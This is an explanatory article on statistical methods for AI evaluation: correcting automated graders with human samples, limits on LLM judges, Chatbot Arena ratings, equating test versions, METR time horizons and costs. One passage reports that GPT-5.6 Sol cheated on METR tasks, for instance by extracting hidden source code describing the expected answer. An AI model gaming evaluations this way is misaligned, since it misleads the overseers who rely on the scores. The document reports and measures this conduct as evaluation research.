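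| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors pass | 138 | 6 | 144 |
| Doctors fail | 24 | 32 | 56 |
| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

The doctors passed 72% of the sample and the grader passed 81%, so the grader was too lenient by 9 points. It passed 80% of the other 1,800 letters, which the doctors didn't see. Subtracting the 9 points gives an estimate of 71%. In general,

corrected score = grader's average on the other items + (human average − grader's average) on the sample.

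If the automated grader's scores are c points too high on average, the first term is too high by c and the bracket is too low by c, so the bias cancels. The evaluator doesn't need to know how large the bias is or where it comes from.

The sample has to be random. If doctors checked only letters that looked suspicious, they would measure the grader's bias on those letters rather than on the whole set. Each model also needs its own human grades, because the bias can differ between models. The correction only brings the grader into line with the doctors, so the corrected score won't reflect any kind of error they overlook.

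The corrected score is also more precise than the doctors' 200 grades alone, with a standard error of 2.8 points instead of 3.2 in this example. The grader and the doctors agree on 85% of the letters, so the difference between their grades varies less from letter to letter than the doctors' grades do.

A slightly different form of the calculation does better still:

corrected score = human average + λ × (grader's average on the other items − grader's average on the sample).

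With λ = 1 this is the same formula as before, and with λ = 0 the grader's results are not used. The grader passed 81% of the sample but only 80% of the other letters, which suggests that the doctors happened to get slightly better letters than average. Their 72% should therefore come down a little, and λ sets how much. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, because the bracket averages zero over many random samples. The best value here is about 0.62, which gives an estimate of 71.4% with a standard error of 2.6 points. Doctors working alone would have to check about 300 letters to be that precise.

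### How many human grades it saves

Suppose automated grades are so plentiful that their average is practically exact. The remaining noise comes from the n items that people grade. If σ_H and σ_A are the standard deviations of the human and automated grades, and ρ is the correlation between them, the variance of the corrected score is

(σ_H² − 2λρσ_Hσ_A + λ²σ_A²) / n.

This is smallest when λ = ρσ_H/σ_A, which gives

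σ_H²(1 − ρ²) / n.

An estimate from human grades alone has a variance of σ_H²/n, so the correction lowers the variance by a fraction ρ². The evaluator can therefore reach the same precision with that fraction fewer human grades. The last column of the table applies this reduction to the 1,052 comparisons needed to detect a 55% win rate.

| Correlation ρ | Human grades saved | Human comparisons needed |
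|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,052 |
| 0.32 | 10% | 944 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 789 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 537 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 200 |

GDPval's automated grader agrees with experts 66% of the time. If there were no ties, and the experts and the grader each picked either side half the time, the correlation would be 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32. The row for 0.32 shows a saving of about 10%. GDPval's real comparisons include ties and lopsided win rates, so the true saving could be higher or lower.

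With an automated grader this weak, a poorly chosen weight can make the estimate less precise. At λ = 1, the variance would be 2(1 − 0.32) = 1.36 times that of the expert grades alone, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the automated grader.

Disagreement among the experts also limits the saving. GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, so under the same assumptions even a free second expert used in place of the grader would save only 18%. A grader that always picked the better deliverable would save 42% if each expert picked it 82% of the time, as in the earlier calculation. The evaluator could not know that this grader was flawless, and would still have to check it against noisy expert grades.

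The saving also depends on having many items that people don't grade. With N such items, it is

ρ² × N/(N + n).

If people grade half of the items, the saving is half as large, and if they grade all of them, the automated grades add nothing. This is a serious problem for tests like GDPval, which has 1,320 tasks. Getting nine tenths of the 10% saving would take nine extra tasks for every task that experts grade, or more than 8,000 in total. The method suits translation better, because evaluators can collect source texts almost for free.

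### From summaries to translation

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, applied this correction to summaries and to answers to questions. They collected 10,000 judgments from crowd workers and found that the correction cut costs by only 7% to 13%.

One reason was that the automatic metrics were poor. For one question-answering system, human judgments had a correlation of 0.31 with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. ROUGE-L gave a correct definition of *onomatopoeia* 0.23 out of 1 because the wording differed from the reference. More than half of the distinct answers in the study were correct but scored below 0.5.

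The other reason was noise in the human judgments. For most of the qualities that Chaganty and colleagues measured, rater noise was about as large as the real variation between outputs, so even a perfect metric would give a saving of only about half. Having workers edit a summary until it was good, instead of scoring it, cut the relative noise to about a third, but each edited summary cost $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a scored one.

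*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave the approach its current name and extended it to other statistics, such as medians and regression coefficients. The method needs no assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. In the original version, poor predictions could make the result less precise than using human labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixed this by adding the adjustable weight λ.

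To compare two translation systems, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies the correction to the difference between their scores on each text. The saving is then the squared correlation between the human and automated differences. This correlation may be lower than the one for single scores, because an automated grader can partly predict human scores by recognising texts that are hard for every system, but that doesn't help it predict which of two systems did better.

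Gao and colleagues tested the method by resampling human scores from six WMT evaluations held between 2022 and 2024. Each trial used human grades for 20 to 200 texts and automated scores for 800 more. When they relied only on scores from GEMBA, a model grader, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time. After they applied the correction, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human grades alone.

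The correction can be unreliable when there are few human grades, because the evaluator must use them to estimate both the weight and the remaining noise. In simulations with small samples, the usual significance test found false differences too often. A permutation test, which compares the observed result with results obtained by randomly reversing the sign of each text's difference, was more reliable but less likely to detect real differences.

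*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a second family of corrections, which model the grader's errors directly. In the hospital example, the grader passed 96% of the letters that doctors found acceptable and 43% of those they rejected. If the same rates hold for the other letters, its 80% pass rate on them implies that (80 − 43)/(96 − 43), or 70%, of them are acceptable. This method divides by the difference between the two rates, so a small difference magnifies any error in them.

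### Choosing which items people grade

Random sampling uses up human grades on outputs that the automated grader nearly always gets right. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule for requesting human grades more often when the automated grader is likely to be wrong. The probability of requesting a human grade should be proportional to the square root of the automated grader's expected squared error on the item. Above a certain threshold of expected error, people should grade every item.

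For example, suppose the grader is wrong on 2% of simple letters and 32% of complicated ones. The square root of 0.32 is four times that of 0.02, so doctors should check complicated letters four times as often. To keep the estimate unbiased, the evaluator applies the inverse propensity weighting described earlier to the corrections. If the two kinds of letter are equally common, checking them at these rates gives the same precision as random sampling with about a quarter fewer doctors' grades.

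The same paper derives how many items people should grade when sampling is random:

share graded by people = √[(c_A/c_H) × M/(V − M)],

where c_A and c_H are the costs of an automated and a human grade, M is the grader's mean squared error, and V is the variance of the human grades. For the original 200 letters, M is 0.15 and V is about 0.20. If a doctor's grade costs $20 and an automated one costs 2 cents, doctors should check about 5% of the letters.

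If the formula gives more than 100%, or M is at least as large as V, people should grade everything. This is the case for a grader with 66% agreement on evenly split comparisons, where M is 0.34 and V is 0.25. A better weight could still save 10%, but the formula misses this because it gives the grader full weight. c_A should also include the cost of producing each new item. If each letter cost $10 to produce, the doctors should check all of them.

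The evidence for choosing items this way is limited. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated GPT-4's win rate against Claude 2.1 on prompts from Chatbot Arena, and needed only about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have required for the same precision. But the expensive rater was a majority vote of ten Gemini evaluations, and the cheap one was a smaller model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. A model may be much better at predicting another model's preferences than at predicting people's.

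They also tested a question-answering dataset with human labels. The correction helped, but choosing items by the grader's uncertainty was only slightly better than choosing them at random, because the uncertainty estimates varied little. In several of their tests, choosing items by the grader's true errors would have done much better. The method would therefore be more useful with graders whose uncertainty estimates better predict their errors.

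*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) trains a separate program to predict where an automated grader will agree with people. On about 55,000 chatbot comparisons, GPT-5.2 agreed with the human preference 68% of the time. If votes were evenly split, using all of GPT-5.2's grades would reduce the number of human grades needed by about 13%, so selecting among them better could help.

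Choosing an automated grader's comparisons carefully helps less if nobody corrects the grader's bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a Llama grader that had to find the best models using 120 comparisons. Careful selection raised the share of the best models it found from 50% to only 51%, but helped more when the analysis also modelled the grader's bias.

*Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) uses automated grades to estimate how people would rate each model on each prompt. This could help evaluators profile a model's strengths and weaknesses when they have too few human grades in each category. The method assumes that patterns in the grades carry over between models and prompts, which the corrected average doesn't require.

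### When the grader is no better than the model

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the automated grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human grades needed by more than half, even with unlimited automated grades.

The theorem makes several assumptions. Each output gets a pass or a fail, and the human grade counts as the truth. People grade a random sample, and the correction uses only the grades, without modelling how the grader behaves on different kinds of prompt. If b is the share of outputs that pass and A is the grader's rate of agreement with the human grades, the theorem requires

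½ ≤ A ≤ b.

In other words, the grader makes mistakes at least as often as the model fails. This naturally describes a yes-or-no quiz in which the grader marks the model's answers by answering the questions itself. The grader's agreement rate is then its own accuracy on the quiz.

The proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that no method allowed by the assumptions has lower variance than the corrected estimate with the best weight. The saving is therefore at most ρ².

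The second step shows that ρ² can't exceed one half. Let r be the probability that an output really passes, given the grader's verdict on it. The human grades have a variance of b(1 − b), and the variance that remains once the verdicts are known is the average of r(1 − r). Dorner and colleagues show that when A ≤ b, this average is at least (1 − b)/2. Dividing by b(1 − b) shows that at least 1/(2b) of the variance remains, so

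ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2b).

The limit is 17% for a model that passes 60% of the time and 44% for one that passes 90% of the time. It approaches 50% only as the pass rate approaches 100%.

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 10 are bad. Each of the three graders in the next table agrees with the experts on 90 outputs, but they save very different amounts of human grading.

| Bad outputs the grader catches | Good outputs it wrongly fails | Human grades saved |
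|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 10 | 44% |

The first grader passes everything, so its verdicts give no information about which outputs are bad. The last one fails 20 outputs, including all 10 bad ones. This narrows the search, but half of the outputs it fails are good. A developer who reports only 90% agreement could be using any of these graders.

Shared mistakes lower the limit further. Suppose that on a yes-or-no quiz, the model is right whenever the grader is right, and on some other questions too. Whenever the model is wrong, the grader is then wrong too, so it marks the model's answer as correct. In this case the correction can save at most 11%.

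Without a correction, such a grader would also rank better models lower. If it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, a model that gets those 80 and five others right will match the grader's answers on 95 questions. A better model that gets ten others right will match on only 90.

In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving for graders on several tests. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, each grader answered the questions itself and marked other models against its own answers. The saving stayed below half except when strong graders evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below half even when GPT-4 graded Llama 3 70B, a case the theorem does not cover because Llama 3 70B is the weaker model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4's verdicts stood in for those of human experts, the saving came close to half for some models but never reached it.

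Graders can provide more information by giving probabilities instead of verdicts. When Llama 3.1 405B did this on MMLU, the savings rose but stayed below half for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When GPT-4 graded two stronger models, the savings were also below half in each of MMLU's 57 subjects.

Newer graders make fewer mistakes than these older ones, but the theorem depends only on how the grader compares with the model under test. It therefore applies to a new grader whenever the model fails less often than the grader makes mistakes.

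### Where the limit does not apply

The theorem usually doesn't apply to close pairwise comparisons. A model that wins half of its comparisons has b = 0.5, which is below the 66% agreement of GDPval's grader. The saving is still small in that case, because the grader's verdicts correlate only weakly with the experts'.

The theorem can start to apply as models improve. The best model in GDPval's updated results won or tied about 74% of its comparisons with professionals. If the grader agreed with experts on 66% of that model's work, counting ties as wins, using the grader could save at most 23% of the expert grades.

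A grader can exceed the limit when checking an output is easier than producing it. With a reference answer, it can mark a mathematics problem that it couldn't solve, and by running a program, it can find a fault that it would miss by reading the code. If the grader makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the theorem's more general form allows it to replace up to seven eighths of the human grades.

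A checkable rubric may also make grading easy enough for a model to reduce the number of human grades needed. In *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), a model grader checked data-analysis plans against a list of criteria. It agreed with individual experts 82% of the time and with their majority vote 87% of the time. If the verdicts on the criteria were evenly split, 82% agreement would save about 42% of individual expert grades, but the saving could be quite different with the real split. The researchers also dropped seven of the 33 criteria to make the grader more reliable, so people would still have to check those points if they mattered.

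In *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (2026), a model grader's scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the average rating of three experts. If the ordinary correlation is similar, using the grader could reduce the number of three-expert ratings needed by about half. Because the correlation is uncertain, the reduction could be from 36% to 67%. It would be smaller for ratings from one expert, which are noisier.

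Even a good automated grader can become less useful as models improve. Suppose a grader with an answer key marks 98% of solutions correctly, and its mistakes are evenly split between good and bad solutions. For a model that solves 70% of the problems, using this grader saves 91% of the human grades. If a later model solves 99%, the grader's 2% error rate is twice the model's failure rate, so the theorem applies and a grader that is still 98% accurate can save at most 33% of the human grades.

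## Keeping evaluations current as models change

An evaluation is most useful while people are still deciding whether to use the models it covers, and that period is short. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. New models came out even faster in July 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists Grok 4.5 on 8 July, GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark 1.1 within two days of it, and Kimi K3 on 16 July.

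### Evaluation time and release dates

Even automatically graded evaluations take longer than their computing time. METR gives each model six attempts at each of its software tasks, or about 1,000 runs in total. In theory these take a day, but the software breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the whole process at one to two weeks or more. After the May 2026 update, METR still had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

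Human grading can take much longer. Grading 1,052 comparisons would take about 1,900 hours at GDPval's 109 minutes each. A hundred experts working ten hours a week would finish in just under two weeks, but twenty would need more than nine, which is most of the time between the two Claude releases. Writing the tasks takes even more work. If each took seven hours to write, the average length of a GDPval task, the hundred experts would need over seven weeks to write 1,052 of them, before any reviews.

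Evaluators can write items and recruit raters before a model comes out, leaving only running, grading and analysis for after the release. But they then have to guess how hard the items should be. METR released a larger set of tasks in late January 2026 and was already describing it as nearly saturated in its progress report for February (METR, 2026).

### Replacing saturated tests

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one score, the Intelligence Index, and replaces tests that no longer separate the best models. In September 2026, eight months after launching version 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and added two tests of office work. The company had held back updates to keep the index stable through several major releases. By the end of October it had moved to version 5.0, which combines nine tests. Artificial Analysis'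 *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 14 older tests or versions as retired.

Replacing a test changes the meaning of the score. Suppose a model scores 90 on one test and 50 on another, and an index averages them to 70. If the evaluator replaces the first test with one on which the model scores 30, the index falls to 40, although the model hasn't changed. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka therefore stores the scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 separately in his gallery of models. A model without a version 5.0 score gets "N/A", even if it has an older score.

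Smaller updates can shift scores too. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models it uses as graders, and scores rose slightly even though the tested models had not changed. In July, the company reported that six labs had a model above 50 on the index, up from two in early June. But Artificial Analysis (2026) had upgraded three of the tests and removed another on 16 June, so the increase measures progress only if both counts use the same version of the index.

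Artificial Analysis also relies increasingly on private tests, which developers can't easily train on. Private tests made up 20% of its index in version 4.1 and 40% in version 4.2, and their weights in version 5.0 add up to 60%. But outsiders can't check private tests for faulty items.

Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that there is no well-understood method for creating meaningful tests for the best models, although there is an expensive one for raising scores.

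### New test sets every year

WMT collects new source texts for each yearly contest, so developers can't train on the test before the contest starts. The fixed schedule also lets organisers book raters in advance and have the same group grade all the systems in a language pair at about the same time. This makes scores within a year fairly comparable.

A developer that releases a model every two and a half months releases about five a year, so most of them will miss an annual contest. Evaluators can test a later model on the contest's published texts, but the model may have trained on them, and new raters may be stricter than those who graded the contest entries.

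Scores from different years are also hard to compare, as with WMT24 and WMT26, because both the texts and the raters change.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena has no fixed test set because visitors supply their own prompts. The site picks two models at random to answer each prompt and hides their names from the voter. A new model can start collecting votes immediately, on the prompts people are currently submitting.

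Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a single rating R. On Arena's scale, the probability that A beats B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A program finds the ratings that make the observed votes most likely. Two models with equal ratings should each win 50% of the time, and a model rated 70 points higher than another should win 60% of the time.

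The rating model can also compare chatbots that voters have never judged side by side. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%. A then leads B by 70 points and C by 141, so it should beat C in 69% of votes. If voters then judge A against C and A wins only 60%, no set of ratings fits all three results. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, the best compromise puts A 47 points above B and B 47 above C. These ratings predict that A will beat B in 57% of votes, B will beat C in 57% and A will beat C in 63%, when the actual figure is 60% for each pair. Such results can occur when people prefer different chatbots for different kinds of prompt.

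Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 100 points to every model's rating would change nothing. To compare ratings over time, the evaluator has to keep enough old models in the voting to put new ones on the same scale. If voters in 2024 compared only A and B, and voters in 2026 compared only C and D, we couldn't tell from the votes whether C is better than A.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

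In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. These companies could test several private variants of a model and publish only the best score. The most extreme case in the paper was a provider that tested 27 private variants.

Choosing the highest score among several model variants exaggerates quality even if the variants are equally good. After 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest score among ten identical variants will be about 10 points too high on average, and the highest among 50 about 14.

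LMArena, the company that runs Arena, gives a similar estimate in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. It rejects the critics' claim that private testing can raise a score by 100 points or more. That figure came from a simulation, and LMArena objects that it depends on how much the critics assumed the variants differ in quality.

This objection is right about luck, but the practice may still be unfair. For the best of ten variants to score 100 points above average, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. Luck alone produces a spread of only about 6, so most of the gain would come from picking a variant that voters actually prefer. LMArena sees this as a benefit because the test helps a company find its best model. However, a company that can test 27 variants has more chances to find a good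 one than a company that tests two. The chosen variant may also suit Arena's visitors without being better at other work.

Even 11 points can matter at the top of the ranking, where the two best models were only 7 points apart in November 2026. LMArena replied that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes after release. But if the original 3,000 votes stay in the calculation, 2,000 new ones reduce an 11-point bias only to about 6.6 points. Counting only the votes cast after release would remove the bias.

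LMArena also disputed two of the study's findings. Singh and colleagues had put the share of open models at 8.8%, but LMArena counted models with downloadable weights, such as Llama and Gemma, and got 40.9%. Singh and colleagues had also reported that training on Arena data raised performance by 112%. LMArena pointed out that this gain was measured on 500 prompts with a model grading the answers, so it doesn't show that human voters would prefer the trained model.

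Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. According to a passage from the study quoted by Willison, the work began with their impression that Arena was showing Cohere's model too rarely. LMArena says that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that it shows the best models more often to give visitors better answers. The Decoder reports that the critics want LMArena to keep every tested variant visible, limit submissions and distribute votes more fairly. Keeping every variant visible would let outsiders calculate the selection bias.

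### A baseline that can be raised

Pairwise comparisons don't have to saturate, because the evaluator can change the opponent. In GDPval the opponent is a human professional, and Patwardhan and colleagues propose switching to a stronger opponent as models improve.

Comparisons with an old opponent, such as a professional, become much less informative long before the models win all of them. Suppose model B would beat model A in 55% of direct comparisons. If A wins half its comparisons with the professional, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that B will win 55%, and telling the two apart takes about 2,100 comparisons per model. If A wins 95%, B should win about 95.9%, and telling them apart takes about 12,000.

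The new opponent could be a better professional, a team with more time or an earlier model. To keep a continuous record, the evaluator also has to compare the new opponent with the old one. If an earlier model beats professionals 74% of the time and a new model beats the earlier one 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the new model would beat professionals 81% of the time. Each added comparison adds sampling error. The prediction could also be wrong if, for example, graders prefer the new model's work to the earlier model's for its layout but would prefer the professional's work to both for its accuracy.

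### Equating one version with another

All four methods eventually change the test, the voters or the opponent. To measure progress across such a change, evaluators need equating, which puts scores from two versions of a test on one scale.

If last year's best model averaged 80 on last year's test and this year's best model averages 80 on this year's, either models haven't improved or the new test is harder. Evaluators can tell which only if both years' evaluations include some of the same models or questions.

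One way to compare scores from different tests is to run the same model on both. If last year's model averaged 80 on the old test but averages only 68 on the new one, the new model's 80 on the new test corresponds to about 92 on the old scale, an improvement of 12 points. The other way is to include some of the same texts in both tests. If the tests share 200 texts, and last year's model averaged 75 on them while the new model averages 87, the improvement is again 12 points.

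Adding 12 points to every new score fails near the top of the scale, where 95 would become 107. Item response theory avoids this by equating difficulties instead of scores. Its zero point is arbitrary, so fitting two years' results separately gives two different scales. If the shared items have an average difficulty of 0.2 on the old scale and −0.6 on the new one, the evaluator adds 0.8 to every new difficulty and ability. A model with an ability of 1.5 on the new scale then has an ability of 2.3 on the old one. If the two scales have units of different sizes, the evaluator also has to rescale the new values.

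Shared models are easier to arrange than shared human candidates. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that language models can answer every item in a large collection, which people can rarely do. The shared model still has to get some items right on the new test, because a score of zero doesn't show how hard the test is. Companies retire old models, so evaluators should store the models' outputs.

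The difficulty of shared items can change between versions. If 20 of the 200 shared items leak and models that used to pass them half the time now always pass, the average pass rate on the shared items rises by five points without any real progress. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* equates the difficulty scales of two language versions using the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking is most stable across languages, then tests every other item for an unusual shift. Evaluators could do the same with two years' results to help find items whose difficulty has changed.

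*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) proposes a scale that can be extended to stronger models. A fixed set of shared items defines the scale. Each item was chosen because at least one reference model passes it 20% to 80% of the time. When a new model is too strong for these items, a program generates harder ones near the limit of the model's ability and places them on the same scale.

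### When the raters change too

Equating human scores is harder, because raters and instructions may change along with the items. Last year's raters graded the old model on the 200 shared texts, and this year's raters graded the new one. If this year's raters give 6 points more for the same work, then 6 of the 12 points of apparent progress come from the raters. A change in instructions, such as a narrower definition of a major error, could have the same effect.

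To correct for changes in rater leniency, this year's raters can regrade some of last year's outputs without knowing how old they are. This takes many judgments because individual scores are noisy. In the English-to-Japanese experiment, the noise was about 18 points, so regrading 200 outputs would measure the change in leniency to within about 3.5 points. Measuring it to within 1 point would take about 2,500 outputs.

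Using a shared model requires no separate correction for rater leniency if the same raters grade both models on the new test, because their leniency raises both scores and cancels out of the difference. But the old model's 12-point drop then reflects both the test's difficulty and the raters' leniency. If the new raters were 6 points more lenient than the previous ones, the new test would be 18 points harder. The leniency also has to be the same for both models. If the new raters overlook subtle errors and the new model makes more of them, the raters will exaggerate its progress.

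METR's January 2026 update shows that changing the test set can shift models' results in different directions, even without human scores. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) measured the same models on its old and new sets of tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower on the new set, and GPT-5's was 55% higher. No single conversion factor can link the two sets, since it would have to lower one model's horizon and raise another's. The long-term trend hardly changed, with the horizon doubling about every 196 days on both sets.

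### Why long tasks make human baselines expensive

To estimate a time horizon, METR pays skilled contractors to do the tasks and records how long they take. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For each model, METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

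Such a baseline costs more for longer tasks. The table assumes three successful attempts per task at $86 an hour, the average rate Mercor advertised.

| Task length | Cost per task | Cost of 30 tasks | One attempt at 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $2,100 | $62,000 | 1 day |
| 40 hours | $10,300 | $310,000 | 1 week |
| 160 hours | $41,300 | $1.2 million | 4 weeks |

If half of the attempts fail, all of these costs roughly double. Hiring more people can speed up a set of tasks, but a four-week task still takes each person four weeks. Unlike with grading, though, evaluators pay for a baseline only once and can reuse it for every later model.

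Evaluators often save money by estimating how long a task would take a person instead of timing someone. METR's January set had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, and only five had measured human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that an error as large as the typical difference between people could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Allowing for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although it could change more if METR gave harder tasks to stronger contractors.

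Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that task difficulty for models hardly increases as the time a human needs rises from 2 to 30 minutes. For a model, going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

### METR's recent estimates

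The estimates have become much less precise as models have improved.

| Model | Date | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older tasks) | December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | June 2026 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
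| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | June 2026 | over 270 hours | not given |

Understanding AI explains that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it passes, and that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. The choice of analysis also matters more for recent models. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed older models' horizons less.

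GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, but based this on scores OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend.

METR published longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), which reports that models are quickly getting better at the skills used in AI research and that these skills are becoming more difficult to test. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).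 Open-ended tasks like this can show weaknesses that automatically graded ones miss, but they bring back the cost of expert grading and the disagreement between graders.

### Expert opinion when tests run out

A developer whose tests are saturated can ask its own researchers what a model can do. This is quick, and the researchers know the work well. But a small survey gives weak evidence. If none of 16 randomly chosen employees thinks that a model could replace a junior researcher, up to 17% of all employees could still think so, at 95% confidence. Employees also have a stake in the result, and they may not see rare abilities in a few weeks of use.

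Developers can measure the model's work inside the company instead. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with internal figures from OpenAI and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from extrapolating beyond the tasks METR has tested. Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic grading. A benchmark horizon can therefore track progress between models without showing how long a job a company can give them.

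Outside experts can review internal evidence too, but readers may not be able to check that evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's central estimate as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. A survey or an outside review can inform a decision about one model, but it tracks progress poorly because nobody can put the next year's opinions on the same scale.

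### Who can afford to keep up

Evaluators pay separately for running the models and for people's time, and the balance varies by test. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives examples of computing costs. One leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models across nine benchmarks, or less than $2 per run. PaperBench, which asks a model to replicate 20 research papers, cost about $8,000 to run with OpenAI's o1 and another $1,320 to grade with a smaller model.

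For short tasks, people's time costs far more than computing. The 1,052 expert comparisons described earlier would cost $164,000 at $86 an hour, while producing the 2,104 outputs at $2 each would cost about $4,200. On PaperBench the two costs could be similar. Each paper has over 400 grading criteria, so at a minute per criterion an expert would take about seven hours and cost $600, compared with $400 to run the model.

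Repeating runs to check reliability multiplies the computing cost, and eight runs would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. The same article reports that evaluators can shrink some simple benchmarks 100-fold or more without changing the rankings much. Ndzomga's filter for medium-difficulty agent tasks, described earlier, saves far less.

Evaluators can spend less on computing if they wait to test a new ability. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. At the slower rate, performance that costs $8,000 to test today would cost about $900 in a year. Waiting doesn't reduce the cost of human grading, because experts' time doesn't become cheaper when computing does. Evaluators who wait also can't warn anyone about a new ability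 before it becomes cheap and widespread. Cottier suggests that testing new abilities thoroughly and on time might cost millions of dollars a year.

Large developers can pay for both the computing and the human work, but they are then evaluating their own models. University groups often can't afford even the computing. Because many groups couldn't pay for the full PaperBench, OpenAI made a version that costs about half as much. WMT spreads its grading costs among sponsors, and Arena relies on visitors who vote for free. Neither approach would easily provide thousands of hours from tax lawyers or doctors.

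If evaluators published every output and grade instead of only the final score, other groups could add a new model without paying to run and grade the old models again. They would also have the old outputs they need for equating, including the ones that new raters should regrade.
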